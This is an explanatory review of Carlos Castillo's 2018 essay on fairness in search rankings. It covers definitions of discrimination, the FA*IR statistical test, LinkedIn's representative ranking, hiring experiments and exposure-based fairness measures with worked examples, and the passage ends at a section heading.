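# Carlos Castillo's essay "Fairness and Transparency in Ranking" (SIGIR Forum, 2018)

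## What the essay argued and how it defined a fair ranking

Information retrieval is the branch of computer science behind search engines. Its systems usually answer a query with a ranking, which is an ordered list of items. For decades the items were mostly documents, and researchers judged a ranking by how well it served the person searching. Recruiters, shoppers and voters now use the same techniques to look for people and firms, and a person ranked near the bottom can be harmed by it. In *Fairness and Transparency in Ranking* (2018), the computer scientist Carlos Castillo asked how a search system should treat the people it ranks.

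Carlos Castillo, of Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, gave "Fairness and Transparency in Ranking" as a keynote at a workshop on data and bias in Turin in October 2018. *SIGIR Forum*, the newsletter of the main professional group for information retrieval, printed it that December (volume 52, number 2, pages 64–71). Most of the essay summarises other researchers' results, but Castillo had helped develop two of the methods it covers. FA\*IR checks how many candidates from protected groups, which law or policy shields from discrimination, appear at each point in a list. The other method trains a ranking model to make groups more equally visible.

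Earlier in 2018, the organisers of SWIRL, an occasional strategy workshop in Lorne, Australia, had invited 60 researchers to discuss the future of information retrieval. *Research Frontiers in Information Retrieval* (Culpepper, Diaz and Smucker, 2018), the workshop's report, listed fairness, accountability, confidentiality and transparency together as one of eight main themes. Castillo cited the report and added that work on these questions was much less developed in search than in machine learning.

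### Whose interest a ranking serves

The traditional approach rests on the probability ranking principle, which Stephen Robertson set out in 1977. The system estimates how likely each item is to be relevant to the query, then sorts the items from most to least likely. Searchers read from the top and stop at a point the system cannot predict. Wherever they stop, this order will on average have shown them at least as many relevant items as any other, provided that the relevance of one item does not depend on the others.

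Suppose a search for an electrician turns up two firms, with estimated chances of 0.71 and 0.70 of suiting the customer. The principle puts the 0.71 firm on top every time. The customer would lose almost nothing if the order were reversed, but the second-place firm may lose most of its calls because searchers look mainly at the top of a list. The principle does not account for that firm's loss.

Castillo objected that when the items are people, and to some extent when they are organisations, communities or places, their interests count too. Castillo (2021), in *Fairness and Transparency in Rankings*, a set of slides for a later version of the talk, listed what is at stake: career success for a job candidate, sales for a seller, votes for a politician, a partner for someone on a dating site. Relevance remains important, but a list can be excellent for the searcher and still harm those it ranks.

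### Discrimination without hostility

Castillo needed a definition of discrimination that could apply to software, and took one from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. An agent X discriminates against Y in relation to Z when Y has a property P that Z lacks (or X believes so), X treats Y worse than X treats or would treat Z, and X does so because of P. This definition covers almost any unequal treatment, including a theatre turning away people without tickets. In the narrower case of group discrimination, P is membership of a socially salient group, and X feels animosity towards the group, or thinks its members inferior or unfit to mix with others. Statistical discrimination is group discrimination based on beliefs X has formed from past evidence.

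The 2021 slides illustrate the last idea with a job interview. An interviewer who rejects a highly qualified woman because women in general are more likely to take parental leave discriminates statistically. Rejecting her because she has said she plans to take leave would not be statistical discrimination, since that reason concerns her own plans.

Castillo then put a computer system in the place of X. He set aside animosity and counted as a statistical belief more or less any internal state that the system derives from its input data. Under this reading, a data-driven system can discriminate statistically even if there is no animosity in the system or its developers.

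The printed essay's argument has a gap. It defines group discrimination partly by hostility or contempt and then sets the hostility aside, which seems to remove part of what made the treatment group discrimination. The slides give a fuller version of Lippert-Rasmussen's condition, which lets the argument work without a motive: either X acts from such motives, or the treatment makes members of the group worse off relative to others.

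The treatment of "belief" is more doubtful. A search engine's count of pages containing the word "plumber" is an internal state derived from data, but nobody would call it a belief about a group. To be equivalent to the interviewer's belief, a learned quantity has to link group membership to an expected outcome and push the person down the list. A negative weight on being a woman does both. A ranker that isn't given the candidate's sex but marks down gaps in employment is a harder case. It may push more women than men down the list, but a man with the same gap would fall just as far, so it is not clear that the ranker treats anyone worse *because of* sex, as the definition requires. Lawyers tend to call such cases indirect discrimination or disparate impact. Castillo's conclusion still holds, because he claims only that these systems *can* discriminate, and one clear case is enough to show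 that. But it does not justify inferring statistical discrimination from a lopsided list alone.

In the slides, Castillo replaced "belief" with "statistically relevant", which he took to mean any information derived from training data. This avoids the question of whether software believes anything. But the new wording is just as broad, and it blurs the difference between properties that are relevant in the world and those that are relevant only in the training data.

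Castillo listed several ways that bias can enter a ranking. Training data may reflect the prejudice of the experts who ordered the example lists. User behaviour may mislead a system that learns from clicks, for instance if searchers tend to click on results of a certain kind. The documents themselves may also differ. Men and women fill in different sections of their résumés at different rates, so a ranker that rewards a completed section would measure how people describe themselves as well as their skill.

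### Three conditions, and how two of them collide

Castillo defined a fair ranking as one with at least these characteristics:

1. Sufficient presence of items from different groups, especially disadvantaged or protected ones. This guards against allocative harm, the loss of a job, sale or other opportunity.
2. Consistent treatment of similar items, whatever their group.
3. Proper representation of items, especially those from protected groups. This guards against representational harm, meaning demeaning or stereotyped portrayal.

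Sufficient presence is a form of group fairness, which looks at groups as wholes. Consistent treatment is individual fairness. The two can pull against each other, as an invented example shows. Six people apply for a job and the system shows the recruiter four of them. Ordered by score, the list contains only men. A rule that at least two of the four must be women changes it:

| Candidate | Score | Shown by score alone | Shown with the rule |
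|---|---|---|---|
| A (man) | 90 | yes | yes |
| B (man) | 88 | yes | yes |
| C (man) | 86 | yes | no |
| D (man) | 85 | yes | no |
| E (woman) | 80 | no | yes |
| F (woman) | 79 | no | yes |

The rule ensures that women are included, but it also drops C, who is two points behind B, in favour of E, who is eight points behind B. If the scores are accurate, C could complain of inconsistent treatment.

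But suppose that the scores understate the women's ability by eight points. E's corrected score is then 88 and F's is 87, so the rule selects the four best candidates, and the apparent conflict came from the inaccurate scores. The 2021 slides make a similar distinction using university admissions. If applicants from poor families get low test marks but outperform others once admitted, raising them in the ranking removes discrimination. If they also do less well after admission, raising them serves equal opportunity, which is a different aim with a different justification. Group and individual fairness really conflict only in the second case, and the essay does not settle which should take priority.

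Castillo does not specify how much presence is sufficient, or what makes two people similar. A year later, participants in a workshop at SIGIR, the field's main conference, doubted that a general answer exists. In their joint report, *FACTS-IR*, Olteanu, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2019) argued that fairness varies with the domain, the period and the people affected. They observed that equal space for each party may be fair in an election, while a search on a scientific question should put the most up-to-date theory first. They wanted lawyers, social scientists and policymakers to help choose the definitions, and a way to decide which measure suits which case. Castillo's conditions, too, seem best read as questions for a designer to answer in each case.

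Castillo later added a fourth condition, an equal level of satisfaction across groups of searchers, in the slides for an April 2021 keynote at a workshop on bias in search and recommendation. Groups may want different things from the same query or respond differently to the same results, so a system tuned to the average user can serve some of them badly.

The workshop series that hosted the keynote had five editions between 2020 and 2024, according to Bellogín, Boratto and colleagues (2025) in *International Workshop on Algorithmic Bias in Search and Recommendation (BIAS 2025)*. They credited the series with helping to create a separate "IR for Good" track at the main European conference on information retrieval, but still described measuring and reducing bias without losing effectiveness as "a major open challenge".

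### Why fairness is not diversity

Search engineers were varying their results long before people talked about fair rankings. A query for "jaguar" might refer to the animal or the car, so a good engine shows some of each. It also avoids returning ten pages that repeat one another. Researchers call this diversity, but a diverse list of people is not necessarily a fair one.

Castillo gave two reasons to distinguish fairness from diversity. The first is that diversity is meant to benefit the searcher, while fairness is meant to benefit those on the list. The second is that diversity is symmetric and fairness is not. A list of nine men and one woman is exactly as diverse by sex as a list of nine women and one man, but in a trade that has long excluded women, the list with nine men is more worrying.

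Fairness and diversity are less separate than this suggests, and Castillo's later work distinguished them less sharply. In *Fairness and Diversity in Information Access Systems*, Porcaro, Castillo and colleagues (2023) kept the two as distinct values but identified where they overlap. Some measures of diversity are highest when every group has an equal share, which one common version of group fairness also requires. Other notions of diversity call for exposure to disadvantaged voices in particular, which makes them as asymmetric as fairness. They concluded that diversity does not guarantee fairness, though promoting it can lead to fair outcomes.

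### Three places to intervene, and the work left over

Castillo grouped methods for fair ranking using a classification from machine learning. Post-processing, or re-ranking, reorders a finished list to meet a fairness rule. In-processing builds the rule into the model's training, so the model learns to weigh fairness against accuracy. Pre-processing corrects the example lists before training. Most of the methods available in 2018 were re-rankers, which are practical because they leave the existing search system unchanged.

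The essay mentioned several open problems in passing. Castillo called representational harm perhaps the least studied kind of harm in information retrieval. A statistical test covering several protected groups at once was still in progress. Pre-processing got one paragraph, which suggested what a method could do but gave no worked-out example. Ways of explaining a ranking to users were new. Castillo closed by looking forward to methods made specifically for search, beyond those adapted from machine learning.

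### Representational harm since 2018

Castillo took the term "representational harm" from the researcher Kate Crawford, who applied it to systems that reinforce the subordination of a group along lines of identity, which can happen without anyone losing a job. The essay's examples, sexualised results for "black women" and stereotyped completions of queries such as "(group) are ...", point to Safiya Noble's book *Algorithms of Oppression*. In an extract in Time, Noble described results from 2013 that sexualised or commercialised Asian, Latina and other girls. She also described a video that the American teenager Kabir Ali posted in 2016, in which an image search for "three black teenagers" returned police mug shots. Single searches like these show that the harm occurs, but not how often or to whom.

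Search suggestions, the completions shown as a person types, became the most closely studied case. In *When Are Search Completion Suggestions Problematic?*, Olteanu, Diaz and Kazai (2020) ran crowd experiments that varied the partial query, the searcher's likely purpose and the list of suggestions. People found some suggestions problematic on their own and others only in combination with what the user had typed, such as "arrested" after a scientist's name. A reviewer who checks suggestions out of context, or a filter based on a list of bad words, will miss the second kind.

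Search companies moderate suggestions, but unevenly. In *Which Stereotypes Are Moderated and Under-Moderated in Search Engine Autocompletion?* (2023), Leidinger and Rogers compared Google, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo. They found that suggestions about sexual orientation, religion, political groups and peoples were heavily moderated, while those about age and gender were moderated much less and still included derogatory stereotypes. In *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu* (2024), Liu, Pinoli and colleagues found that both engines made negative suggestions about every social group examined, but differed in how they suppressed or altered queries.

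The results on YouTube were more mixed. For *Examining Racial Stereotypes in YouTube Autocomplete Suggestions* (2024), Ha, Kong and Jhaver entered 84 query fragments for each of four racial groups in the summer of 2023. They did this from five American states, without logging in, and collected 241 distinct suggestions. Many repeated old stereotypes about appearance, ability or manners. Others expressed resistance to racism, and some that looked offensive referred to comedy by members of the group concerned. Because the study sorted suggestions by theme, it shows what kinds exist but gives little indication of how many people see each kind.

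Which autocomplete suggestions should be removed depends partly on who decides. Jhaver (2026), in *Users' Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions*, interviewed 20 regular search engine users. They broadly agreed that companies should remove plainly inappropriate suggestions, and they expected more of search engines than of social media. They found it hard to say where to draw the line in borderline cases. They wanted an easily found button for reporting a suggestion, an explanation of the outcome, and their own filters.

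Research on image search raises a different question about what "proper" representation would look like. *Online images amplify gender bias* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024) found that the spread of online images significantly worsens gender bias. The bias in search results looks smaller in politics. *Campaigning through the lens of Google* (2025), an audit of searches before the 2023 Swiss elections, put women at about 39% of the people in image results. Women appeared as often as men only in searches specifically for women candidates.

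Rohrbach, Makhortykh and Sydorova (2026), in *The Prevalence and Consequences of Women’s Algorithmic Underrepresentation*, extended the audit to 56 countries. They searched Google for the name of each national legislature plus the word "person" in the country's main language, kept the first 75 images, and used commercial software to classify the faces as male or female. Women made up 29.2% of the people shown for lower or single chambers and 28.1% for upper chambers, which is slightly above their actual share of parliamentary seats worldwide but well short of half. Castillo's definition does not say whether proper representation means accuracy, a standard Google's results met, or parity, which they did not meet.

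In experiments by the same team, participants who saw results with unusually few women or nonwhite politicians underestimated those groups' share of seats by roughly ten percentage points. That misperception lowered their estimate of such candidates' chances of winning and their sense that government listens to people like them. The lists in the experiments were more skewed than the ones Google typically returned, so ordinary results probably have a smaller effect.

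The same problem has since appeared in products built on language models. In *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?* (2024), Leidinger and Rogers adapted their test of search suggestions, giving models unfinished sentences about social groups and scoring the replies for refusals, toxicity, sentiment and regard. Adding a safety instruction improved the replies. Toxic replies persisted above all for ethnic groups and sexual orientation, two of the areas that search engines had moderated most heavily, which suggests that the lessons from moderating search had not been applied to language models.

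In *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*, a paper from the image-sharing company Pinterest, Herlihy, Xi and colleagues (2026) examined generative models that operate inside recommendation systems, unseen by users. Such a system may wrongly guess a user's sex, race or age and then rely on the guess, or it may discard an attribute that the user deliberately typed. The second error can come from a filter meant to avoid stereotypes, so an attempt to prevent one representational harm may cause another. The paper offers a taxonomy and a causal analysis but does not establish how often either error occurs on a working platform.

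## Counting protected candidates at each point in the list

Castillo's condition of sufficient presence does not specify how many candidates from a disadvantaged group are enough. Under the methods that the essay calls probability-based, a list is unfair if a fair random process would rarely place so few of these protected candidates near the top.

### A ranking made by coin tosses

The random process comes from Yang and Stoyanovich's *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs* (2016). It puts the protected candidates in one queue and everyone else in another, each sorted by relevance, and then fills the list from the top. With probability p, the next place goes to the best remaining protected candidate, and otherwise it goes to the best remaining candidate in the other queue, so the order within each group is preserved. When one queue runs out, the remaining places go to the rest of the other.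 At p = 0, all the protected candidates come after everyone else, and at p = 0.5 the groups mix evenly.

Yang and Stoyanovich wrote this procedure, which they call an "unfair ranking generator", to produce data with a known degree of bias, and used the data to test measures of unfairness. The simplest measure compares the protected group's share of the top 10, top 20, top 30 and so on with its share of the whole list, then adds up the differences, giving less weight to those further down. The total shows which of two lists is more lopsided, but not whether chance could explain the imbalance in either.

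### The FA\*IR test

*FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017), which Castillo co-wrote, turned the coin-toss procedure into a fairness test. If the top k places contain x protected candidates, the test uses the binomial distribution to find the chance that k tosses would produce x or fewer. The top k places fail if that chance is at or below a threshold α. A list passes only if its top k places pass for every k.

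With p = 0.5, α = 0.1 and a list of ten, the calculation is the same as for ten fair coin tosses, which have 1,024 equally likely outcomes. Only 56 of these correspond to two or fewer protected candidates. That is a probability of 0.055, which is below α, so a list with only two protected candidates fails. Another 120 outcomes correspond to exactly three, which raises the probability of three or fewer to 0.172, so a list with three passes. The same calculation for shorter portions of the list requires at least one protected candidate in the first four places, two in the first seven and three in the first nine.

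The test is lenient, because it rejects only lists that chance would rarely produce. This matters most for small groups. For example, p could come from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's goal that people with disabilities make up 12% of workers in federal agencies. With p = 0.12 and α = 0.1, a list can pass with no disabled candidates in the first 18 places, so an employer who reads only the first ten names may not see any.

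Zehlike and colleagues illustrated the test with searches from January 2017 on XING, a job platform used mostly in German-speaking countries. They counted whichever sex was in the minority as the protected group, which meant men for market research analysts. With p = 0.4 and α = 0.1, a list needs at least one minority candidate in the first five places and at least two in the first nine.

| Search | Minority | Number in top ten | Result at p = 0.4 |
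|---|---|---|---|
| Economist | Women | 1 | Fails: only one in the first nine (chance 0.071) |
| Market research analyst | Men | 2 | Passes |
| Copywriter | Women | 1, in seventh place | Fails: none in the first five (chance 0.078) |

At p = 0.5, the list of market research analysts fails as well, since it would need three men in the top ten.

Whether a ranking passes the test therefore depends on p, which the test does not provide. Zehlike and colleagues expected users to take p from a voluntary commitment or a legal mandate, such as Spain's rule that women must make up at least 40% of political candidates in larger voting districts. They also expected users to know already that the original order rests on unreasonable grounds. A failed test shows that chance is a poor explanation for a shortage of protected candidates, but not whether the cause is a biased score or a real difference in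 qualifications.

### Why the threshold needs correcting

A fair list of ten could fail at any of its ten top portions. With p = 0.5 and α = 0.1, about 6.3% of lists made by fair coin tosses fail at the fourth place because the first four contain no protected candidate. Another 3.1% fail at the seventh place and 3.5% at the ninth. Altogether, 12.9% of fair lists fail, more than the intended 10%, and the excess grows with the length of the list.

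FA\*IR applies a stricter threshold to each portion so that the failure rate for the whole list is α. With p = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the corrected threshold is 0.031 for a list of 40 and 0.0084 for a list of 1,500. The standard correction for independent tests would be much stricter, at about 0.003 for a list of 40. It would overcorrect because the portions overlap. A list that is short of protected candidates in its top eight is probably short in its top nine too.

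In very short lists, no threshold gives exactly the intended rate, because candidates come in whole numbers. For ten places at p = 0.5, the failure rate drops straight from 11.1% to 7.5% when the threshold falls below 0.0625. Zehlike and colleagues left the correction out of the XING example for simplicity, but applying it does not change any of the three verdicts.

### From test to re-ranking

The same minimum counts can be used to repair a list that fails. FA\*IR keeps the two queues but fills each place by a rule instead of a coin toss. If the minimum count requires another protected candidate at the current place, the best remaining one goes there. Otherwise, the place goes to the best remaining candidate from either queue.

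With p = 0.4 and the uncorrected counts, the rule leaves the first four men in the copywriter list where they are. The woman in seventh place moves up to fifth, and the next-best woman moves from below the top ten to ninth. Three men drop one place, and the man in tenth place drops out of the top ten. A list that already meets the minimum counts stays in order of score.

Zehlike and colleagues defined a candidate's loss as the gap between that person's score and the lowest score ranked above them. They proved that, among all lists that meet the minimum counts and keep each group in order, FA\*IR first minimises the largest loss among those left out, and then the largest loss among those included. Because loss is calculated for each person, an employer can see who lost out and by how much, which makes the conflict between group and individual fairness visible. The guarantee depends on having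 enough protected candidates, and if they run out, the lower part of the list may fall short of the minimum counts.

### Drawing from a finite pool

Taking one candidate from a real pool changes the mix of those who remain, whereas a coin's odds stay the same on every toss. *hyperFA\*IR* (Cartier van Dissel, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces coin tosses with random draws from the actual pool, without putting anyone back. The number of protected candidates in the top k then follows the hypergeometric distribution, which varies less than the binomial.

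Suppose 20 people apply, 10 of them protected. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten of the 20, and 16,526 of these include three or fewer protected candidates, a probability of 0.089. This is below α = 0.1, so a top ten with three protected candidates fails the test. It passes under the coin-toss model, where the probability of three or fewer is 0.172.

That result comes from a single test of the top ten. Testing every top portion again requires a lower threshold, which for this pool is just under 0.085, and three in the top ten then passes. The finite-pool test remains stricter, however, because it requires protected candidates to appear earlier, as these minimum counts show:

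| Number of top places | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss, threshold 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Coin toss, corrected | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Finite pool, threshold 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Finite pool, corrected | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The corrected threshold is hard to calculate exactly for a finite pool, so Cartier van Dissel and colleagues estimated it by simulation. They shuffled the pool many times, recorded the lowest chance for any top portion of each list, and set the threshold so that only a share α of the shuffled lists would fail.

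The finite-pool model also detects problems near the bottom of a list. In one group of students at an elite university, ranked by grades, roughly the bottom 30% were all men. The finite-pool test gave this list a score of 1.7%, below the 10% threshold, but the coin-toss test did not flag it. The choice of model matters mainly for shortlists and admissions. When a list takes less than about a tenth of the pool, the two models give nearly the same result. The basic version of hyperFA\*IR uses the group's share of the pool as its target, so a higher target requires an extension that gives protected candidates extra weight in the draw.

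### Several groups at once

FA\*IR handles one protected group. Celis, Straszak and Vishnoi (2017), in *Ranking with Fairness Constraints*, had already set out the more general problem of finding the most useful list when every group has a lower and an upper limit on its numbers in each top portion of the list. FA\*IR is a special case with only lower limits for one group, but it adds a statistical method for setting the limits, which the general problem takes as given.

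If each candidate belongs to only one group, a computer can find the best list quickly, because each place counts towards one group's limits. Overlapping groups make the problem much harder. Placing an older Black woman near the top counts towards the limits for age, race and sex at once, so a choice that satisfies one limit may make another impossible to meet further down. Celis and colleagues proved that when candidates can belong to three or more groups, even deciding whether any acceptable list exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. They also found a fast approximate method for cases with only upper limits and plenty of suitable candidates, but its lists can contain up to twice as many members of a group as the limit allows.

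Castillo's essay described a version of the FA\*IR test for several groups as work in progress. Zehlike, Sühr and colleagues, including Castillo, completed it in *Fair Top-k Ranking with multiple protected groups* (2022). In effect, the coin becomes a weighted die with one side for each protected group and one for everyone else. A single minimum count per place is no longer enough, because two candidates from one group and one from another may be as acceptable as the reverse. The algorithm therefore has to track a branching set of combinations.

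In *Generalizing Fair Top-k Selection*, Cai (2026) looked for scoring formulas that are fair to several groups and close to an existing formula. Cai disputed the suggestion in earlier studies that adding groups has little effect on running time.

Treating each group separately can still miss people who belong to more than one. A list might include enough women and enough disabled people but no disabled women. *Intersectional Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* (Mathioudakis, Barnabo and colleagues, 2020), which Castillo co-wrote, addresses this problem in university admissions. It divides students by three levels of family income, two types of school and two levels of regional development, making 12 groups. Average admission scores in the most and least privileged groups differed by more than 60 points on a scale that runs to 850. In highly developed regions, attending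 a private school was associated with a gain of about 35 points for high-income students but only about 10 for low-income students, so the disadvantages did not simply add up.

Giving each combination its own group avoids the problem of overlapping groups, since every student belongs to exactly one of the 12. The method adds up the scores of the selected students and subtracts a penalty for differences in admission rates, weighted as the policymaker chooses. Mathioudakis and colleagues tested it on about 75,000 students who had won places in 2017, as if they had all applied to one programme. Equalising admission rates lowered the average score of those admitted by about 10 points when the programme took 5% of applicants, and by about 2.5 points when it took half.

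The loss looks small, but it might be larger in a full pool, because the data left out applicants who had not won a place anywhere. Each added attribute also multiplies the number of groups, and some become tiny. In the most selective real programmes, some of the most disadvantaged groups had almost no applicants, and the researchers had to ignore groups with fewer than three. Their method decides only who gets in, not the order of the names.

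Counting is also difficult for age and income, because they have no natural groups. Any cut-off is a problem. One at 40, for example, puts people aged 39 and 41 in different groups but people aged 41 and 70 in the same group. *Fair Bubble Sort* (Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues, 2026) avoids cut-offs by comparing every pair of candidates. If the older person ranks lower in most pairs, the list is skewed by age. The method repeatedly swaps adjacent candidates whose order adds to the skew, until the skew falls to a chosen limit.

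For example, ten candidates form 45 pairs. Suppose the older person ranks lower in 35 of them and higher in 10, a difference of 25, or 56% of all pairs. Each swap reduces the difference by two, so eight swaps bring it down to 9, or 20%. Ferrara and colleagues proved that this method changes the order of as few pairs as possible. However, their measure can be zero for a list that puts middle-aged people above both the young and the old, because the two patterns cancel out. It also gives the top of the list no extra weight, so the swaps may all happen where few people look.

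### Representative ranking at LinkedIn

LinkedIn adopted a simpler counting rule for Recruiter, its search tool for employers, which Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) described in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*. If a group's target share is p, the top k places should contain p × k of its members, rounded down for the minimum and up for the maximum. With a target of one half, five of the top ten must come from the group, whereas FA\*IR requires three. At each place, the method takes the best candidate from the groups about to fall below their minimum. If there are no such groups, it takes the best candidate from those that have not reached their maximum. This always meets the minimums for up to three groups, but with four or more, two groups may need the same place.

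LinkedIn made a policy choice to set the target for each search to the gender mix of all members who matched the recruiter's criteria, using genders it had inferred. Geyik and colleagues argued that this target was easier to explain than a significance test, and that recruiters would find the same mix in their results as in the talent pool. But if the criteria screen out women, the target share of women falls too.

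LinkedIn tested the method for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users, giving a random half the new ranking. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. On average, the worse-represented gender in the top 100 went from roughly 77% of its target share to 99%. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates answered positively each changed by no more than about 1%, which was not statistically significant. LinkedIn then extended the new ranking to all Recruiter users.

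The better representation mainly shows that the software applied its rule. The message counts are more informative because they suggest that employers lost nothing noticeable. But the published results do not give message counts by gender, so they do not show whether women heard from more recruiters or got more jobs.

### Whether employers choose differently

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested the effect on choices directly. They recruited 1,079 people in the United States through an online work platform to act as employers. For each of three kinds of job, participants chose four of ten candidates in order of preference. The researchers took the candidates from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring freelancers, and changed their names. They picked lists of seven men and three women in which TaskRabbit had placed at most one woman in the top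 five.

Each participant saw candidates in TaskRabbit's own order, a random order, or a fair order. The fair order used LinkedIn's method with a target of 42% women, the share of women on the site, and put the women in second, fourth and sixth place. The table gives the percentage of women among participants' first choices, then among all four choices.

| Job | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | Fair order |
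|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3 / 23.3 | 22.0 / 27.3 | 27.7 / 28.5 |
| Event staffing | 15.6 / 29.9 | 22.3 / 30.5 | 28.7 / 32.4 |
| Shopping | 20.7 / 28.5 | 24.5 / 31.3 | 27.8 / 32.9 |

The fair order raised women's share of first choices by 7 to 17 percentage points, but their share of all four choices by only 2.5 to 5. Employers who could pick several people had often included a woman anyway, so the new order mostly moved women up employers' lists of preferences. A random order alone produced more than half of the gain in first choices, so much of the benefit came from undoing an order that had put women near the bottom.

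The effect also depended on the candidates' records. It was largest where the men and women had similar profiles, and generally smaller where the men had completed far more jobs. Where the women's records were slightly better, participants already chose them for more than 40% of places, and the fair order made little difference.

Employers' own preferences limited the effect too. For moving jobs, participants were less likely to choose women than men with similar records and positions. Sühr and colleagues also ran a version that swapped the candidates' genders, making men the minority. With the fair order, minority men won 30.9% of the places in moving jobs, and minority women won 28.5%. In event staffing and shopping, minority women did better than minority men.

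The participants had little at stake beyond a promised bonus of 15 cents, and a real employer might study the candidates more carefully and rely less on their order. But all ten candidates fitted on one page, and moving a candidate up could matter more on a site where recruiters scroll through hundreds of names and stop early.

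## Sharing out exposure and attention

Rules like FA\*IR count how many protected candidates reach the top ten, but a candidate in first place gets far more attention than one in tenth. Castillo described a second family of measures, which he called attention-based. These give each position a value and add up the values of the positions each group holds.

### Exposure in proportion to relevance

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, proposed the main rule. Each position j has a visibility v(j), the share of searchers who look there. A company can estimate it from clicks or eye-tracking, but researchers usually assume a formula such as 1/log₂(1 + j). A candidate's exposure is the visibility of their position. If the order varies from search to search, exposure is the average visibility, weighted by how often the candidate appears in each position. Exposure(G) is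 the mean exposure of the members of group G, and U(G) is their mean relevance. A ranking is fair to groups 0 and 1 when

Exposure(G₀) / U(G₀) = Exposure(G₁) / U(G₁)

Singh and Joachims illustrated the problem with six applicants for a software job. A relevance of 0.80 means that 80% of the employers who make this search would find the applicant suitable.

| Position | Applicant | Relevance | Visibility |
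|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Man | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Woman | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Woman | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Woman | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The men's mean exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39. The women are only 0.03 less relevant on average, but they get 45% less exposure. Singh and Joachims put the loss at 30%, which roughly matches the absolute gap of 0.32 rather than the relative loss of 45%.

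No fixed order of these six people satisfies the rule exactly, so Singh and Joachims used a probabilistic ranking, which shows different orders with set probabilities. Showing the men first in 53% of searches and the women first in 47% gives the men a mean exposure of 0.56 and the women 0.54, in proportion to their mean relevance of 0.79 and 0.76. The ranking's usefulness to employers, measured by multiplying each applicant's relevance by the visibility of their position and adding the results, falls by only about 0.5%. Using a mixture of orders that interleave men and women reduces the loss to about 0.4%.

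To find the best mixture, the method fills in a table of probabilities with a row for each candidate and a column for each position, where every row and column adds up to one. The fairness rule and the total relevance are both linear in these probabilities, so standard software can find the best table quickly, without trying every order. The method then splits the table into a weighted set of ordinary rankings (at most 26 for six candidates), and the system draws one for each search. Singh and Joachims suggested tying the draw to the searcher's identity, so that repeating a search gives the same list. One employer might then always see the men first, and the fairness rule would hold only across employers.

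A simpler rule would give both groups equal exposure whatever their relevance. If the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, they would still get half the exposure, and roughly every second result would be useless to the employer. The proportional rule avoids this, but it can't always be satisfied. In a list of three men and three women, putting all the men first gives them only 1.8 times the women's exposure, so no mixture of orders can satisfy the rule if the men are 40 times as relevant.

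Following Singh and Joachims, Castillo calls a departure from the proportional rule *disparate treatment* and a departure from a version based on expected clicks *disparate impact*. The click version requires each group's average chance of a click to be proportional to its average relevance. In the simplest model, a candidate's chance of a click is exposure multiplied by relevance, so relevance appears on both sides of the equation and almost cancels out. The click version therefore requires nearly equal exposure. For the six applicants, the men would have to come first in almost exactly half of all searches.

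### Balancing attention over many searches

A ranking can be fair to groups and still treat individuals very unequally. In the 53–47 mixture, the man with a relevance of 0.80 has an exposure of 0.73, while the man with 0.78 has only 0.43. In *Equity of Attention*, Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) sought to make each person's attention proportional to their relevance. A single list can rarely achieve this, since two equally relevant people cannot share first place. They therefore amortised attention, balancing it over a series of searches.

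Suppose that two people, A and B, are equally relevant, and that first place has a visibility of 1 and second place 0.63. After one search with A in first place, A has received 0.37 more visibility than B. If B comes first in the next search, each has received a total of 1.63. When one person is more relevant, that person comes first more often. For example, if all attention goes to first place and A deserves 60% of it, A comes first in three searches out of five.

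The system keeps a running total of the attention each person has received and the attention their relevance has earned. For each new search, it picks the order that brings the two totals closest together, as long as the list keeps at least a set fraction of its original quality. If that fraction is one, only people with tied scores can change places, while a fraction of zero allows any order.

Biega and colleagues tested this on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, with between 1,728 and 4,529 listings per city and guests' ratings as the measure of relevance. In one test they repeated a single ranking 20,000 times and assumed that all attention went to the top listing. When they sorted by rating alone, the gap between earned and received attention grew steadily. When they used their method with no floor on ranking quality, the gap stayed low and fell almost to zero each time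 every listing had taken a turn at the top. Many of the best listings had tied ratings, so the first swaps did not lower ranking quality. When the searches rotated among seven kinds of rating, such as cleanliness and location, the method worked well even with the strictest floor.

The method worked less well where relevance varied more. On artificial data in which relevance fell exponentially, again with all attention going to first place, any requirement to keep half or more of the original ranking quality left the order unchanged. In about 20,000 queries from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, each author appeared in few lists, so balancing took longer. All these tests used a formula to calculate attention. They show that the totals can be balanced, but not that Airbnb hosts would get a fairer share of bookings.

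In their 2018 papers, Singh and Joachims and Biega and colleagues each presented the other's idea as a special case of their own. Singh and Joachims pointed out that individuals are groups of one. Biega and colleagues argued that if everyone gets attention in proportion to relevance, every group does too. The second argument shows that the individual rule is stricter, since the 53–47 mixture passes only the group rule.

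Both approaches also take the relevance scores as given. In a footnote, Singh and Joachims noted that the women's slightly lower scores might come from 3% of employers being biased against women, but they set the problem aside. If so, the "fair" mixture still gives men extra exposure because of prejudice. Biega and colleagues used the system's predictions as a proxy for what people deserve. They suggested equal attention for everyone when a platform suspects bias but cannot confidently correct it.

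### Building exposure into training

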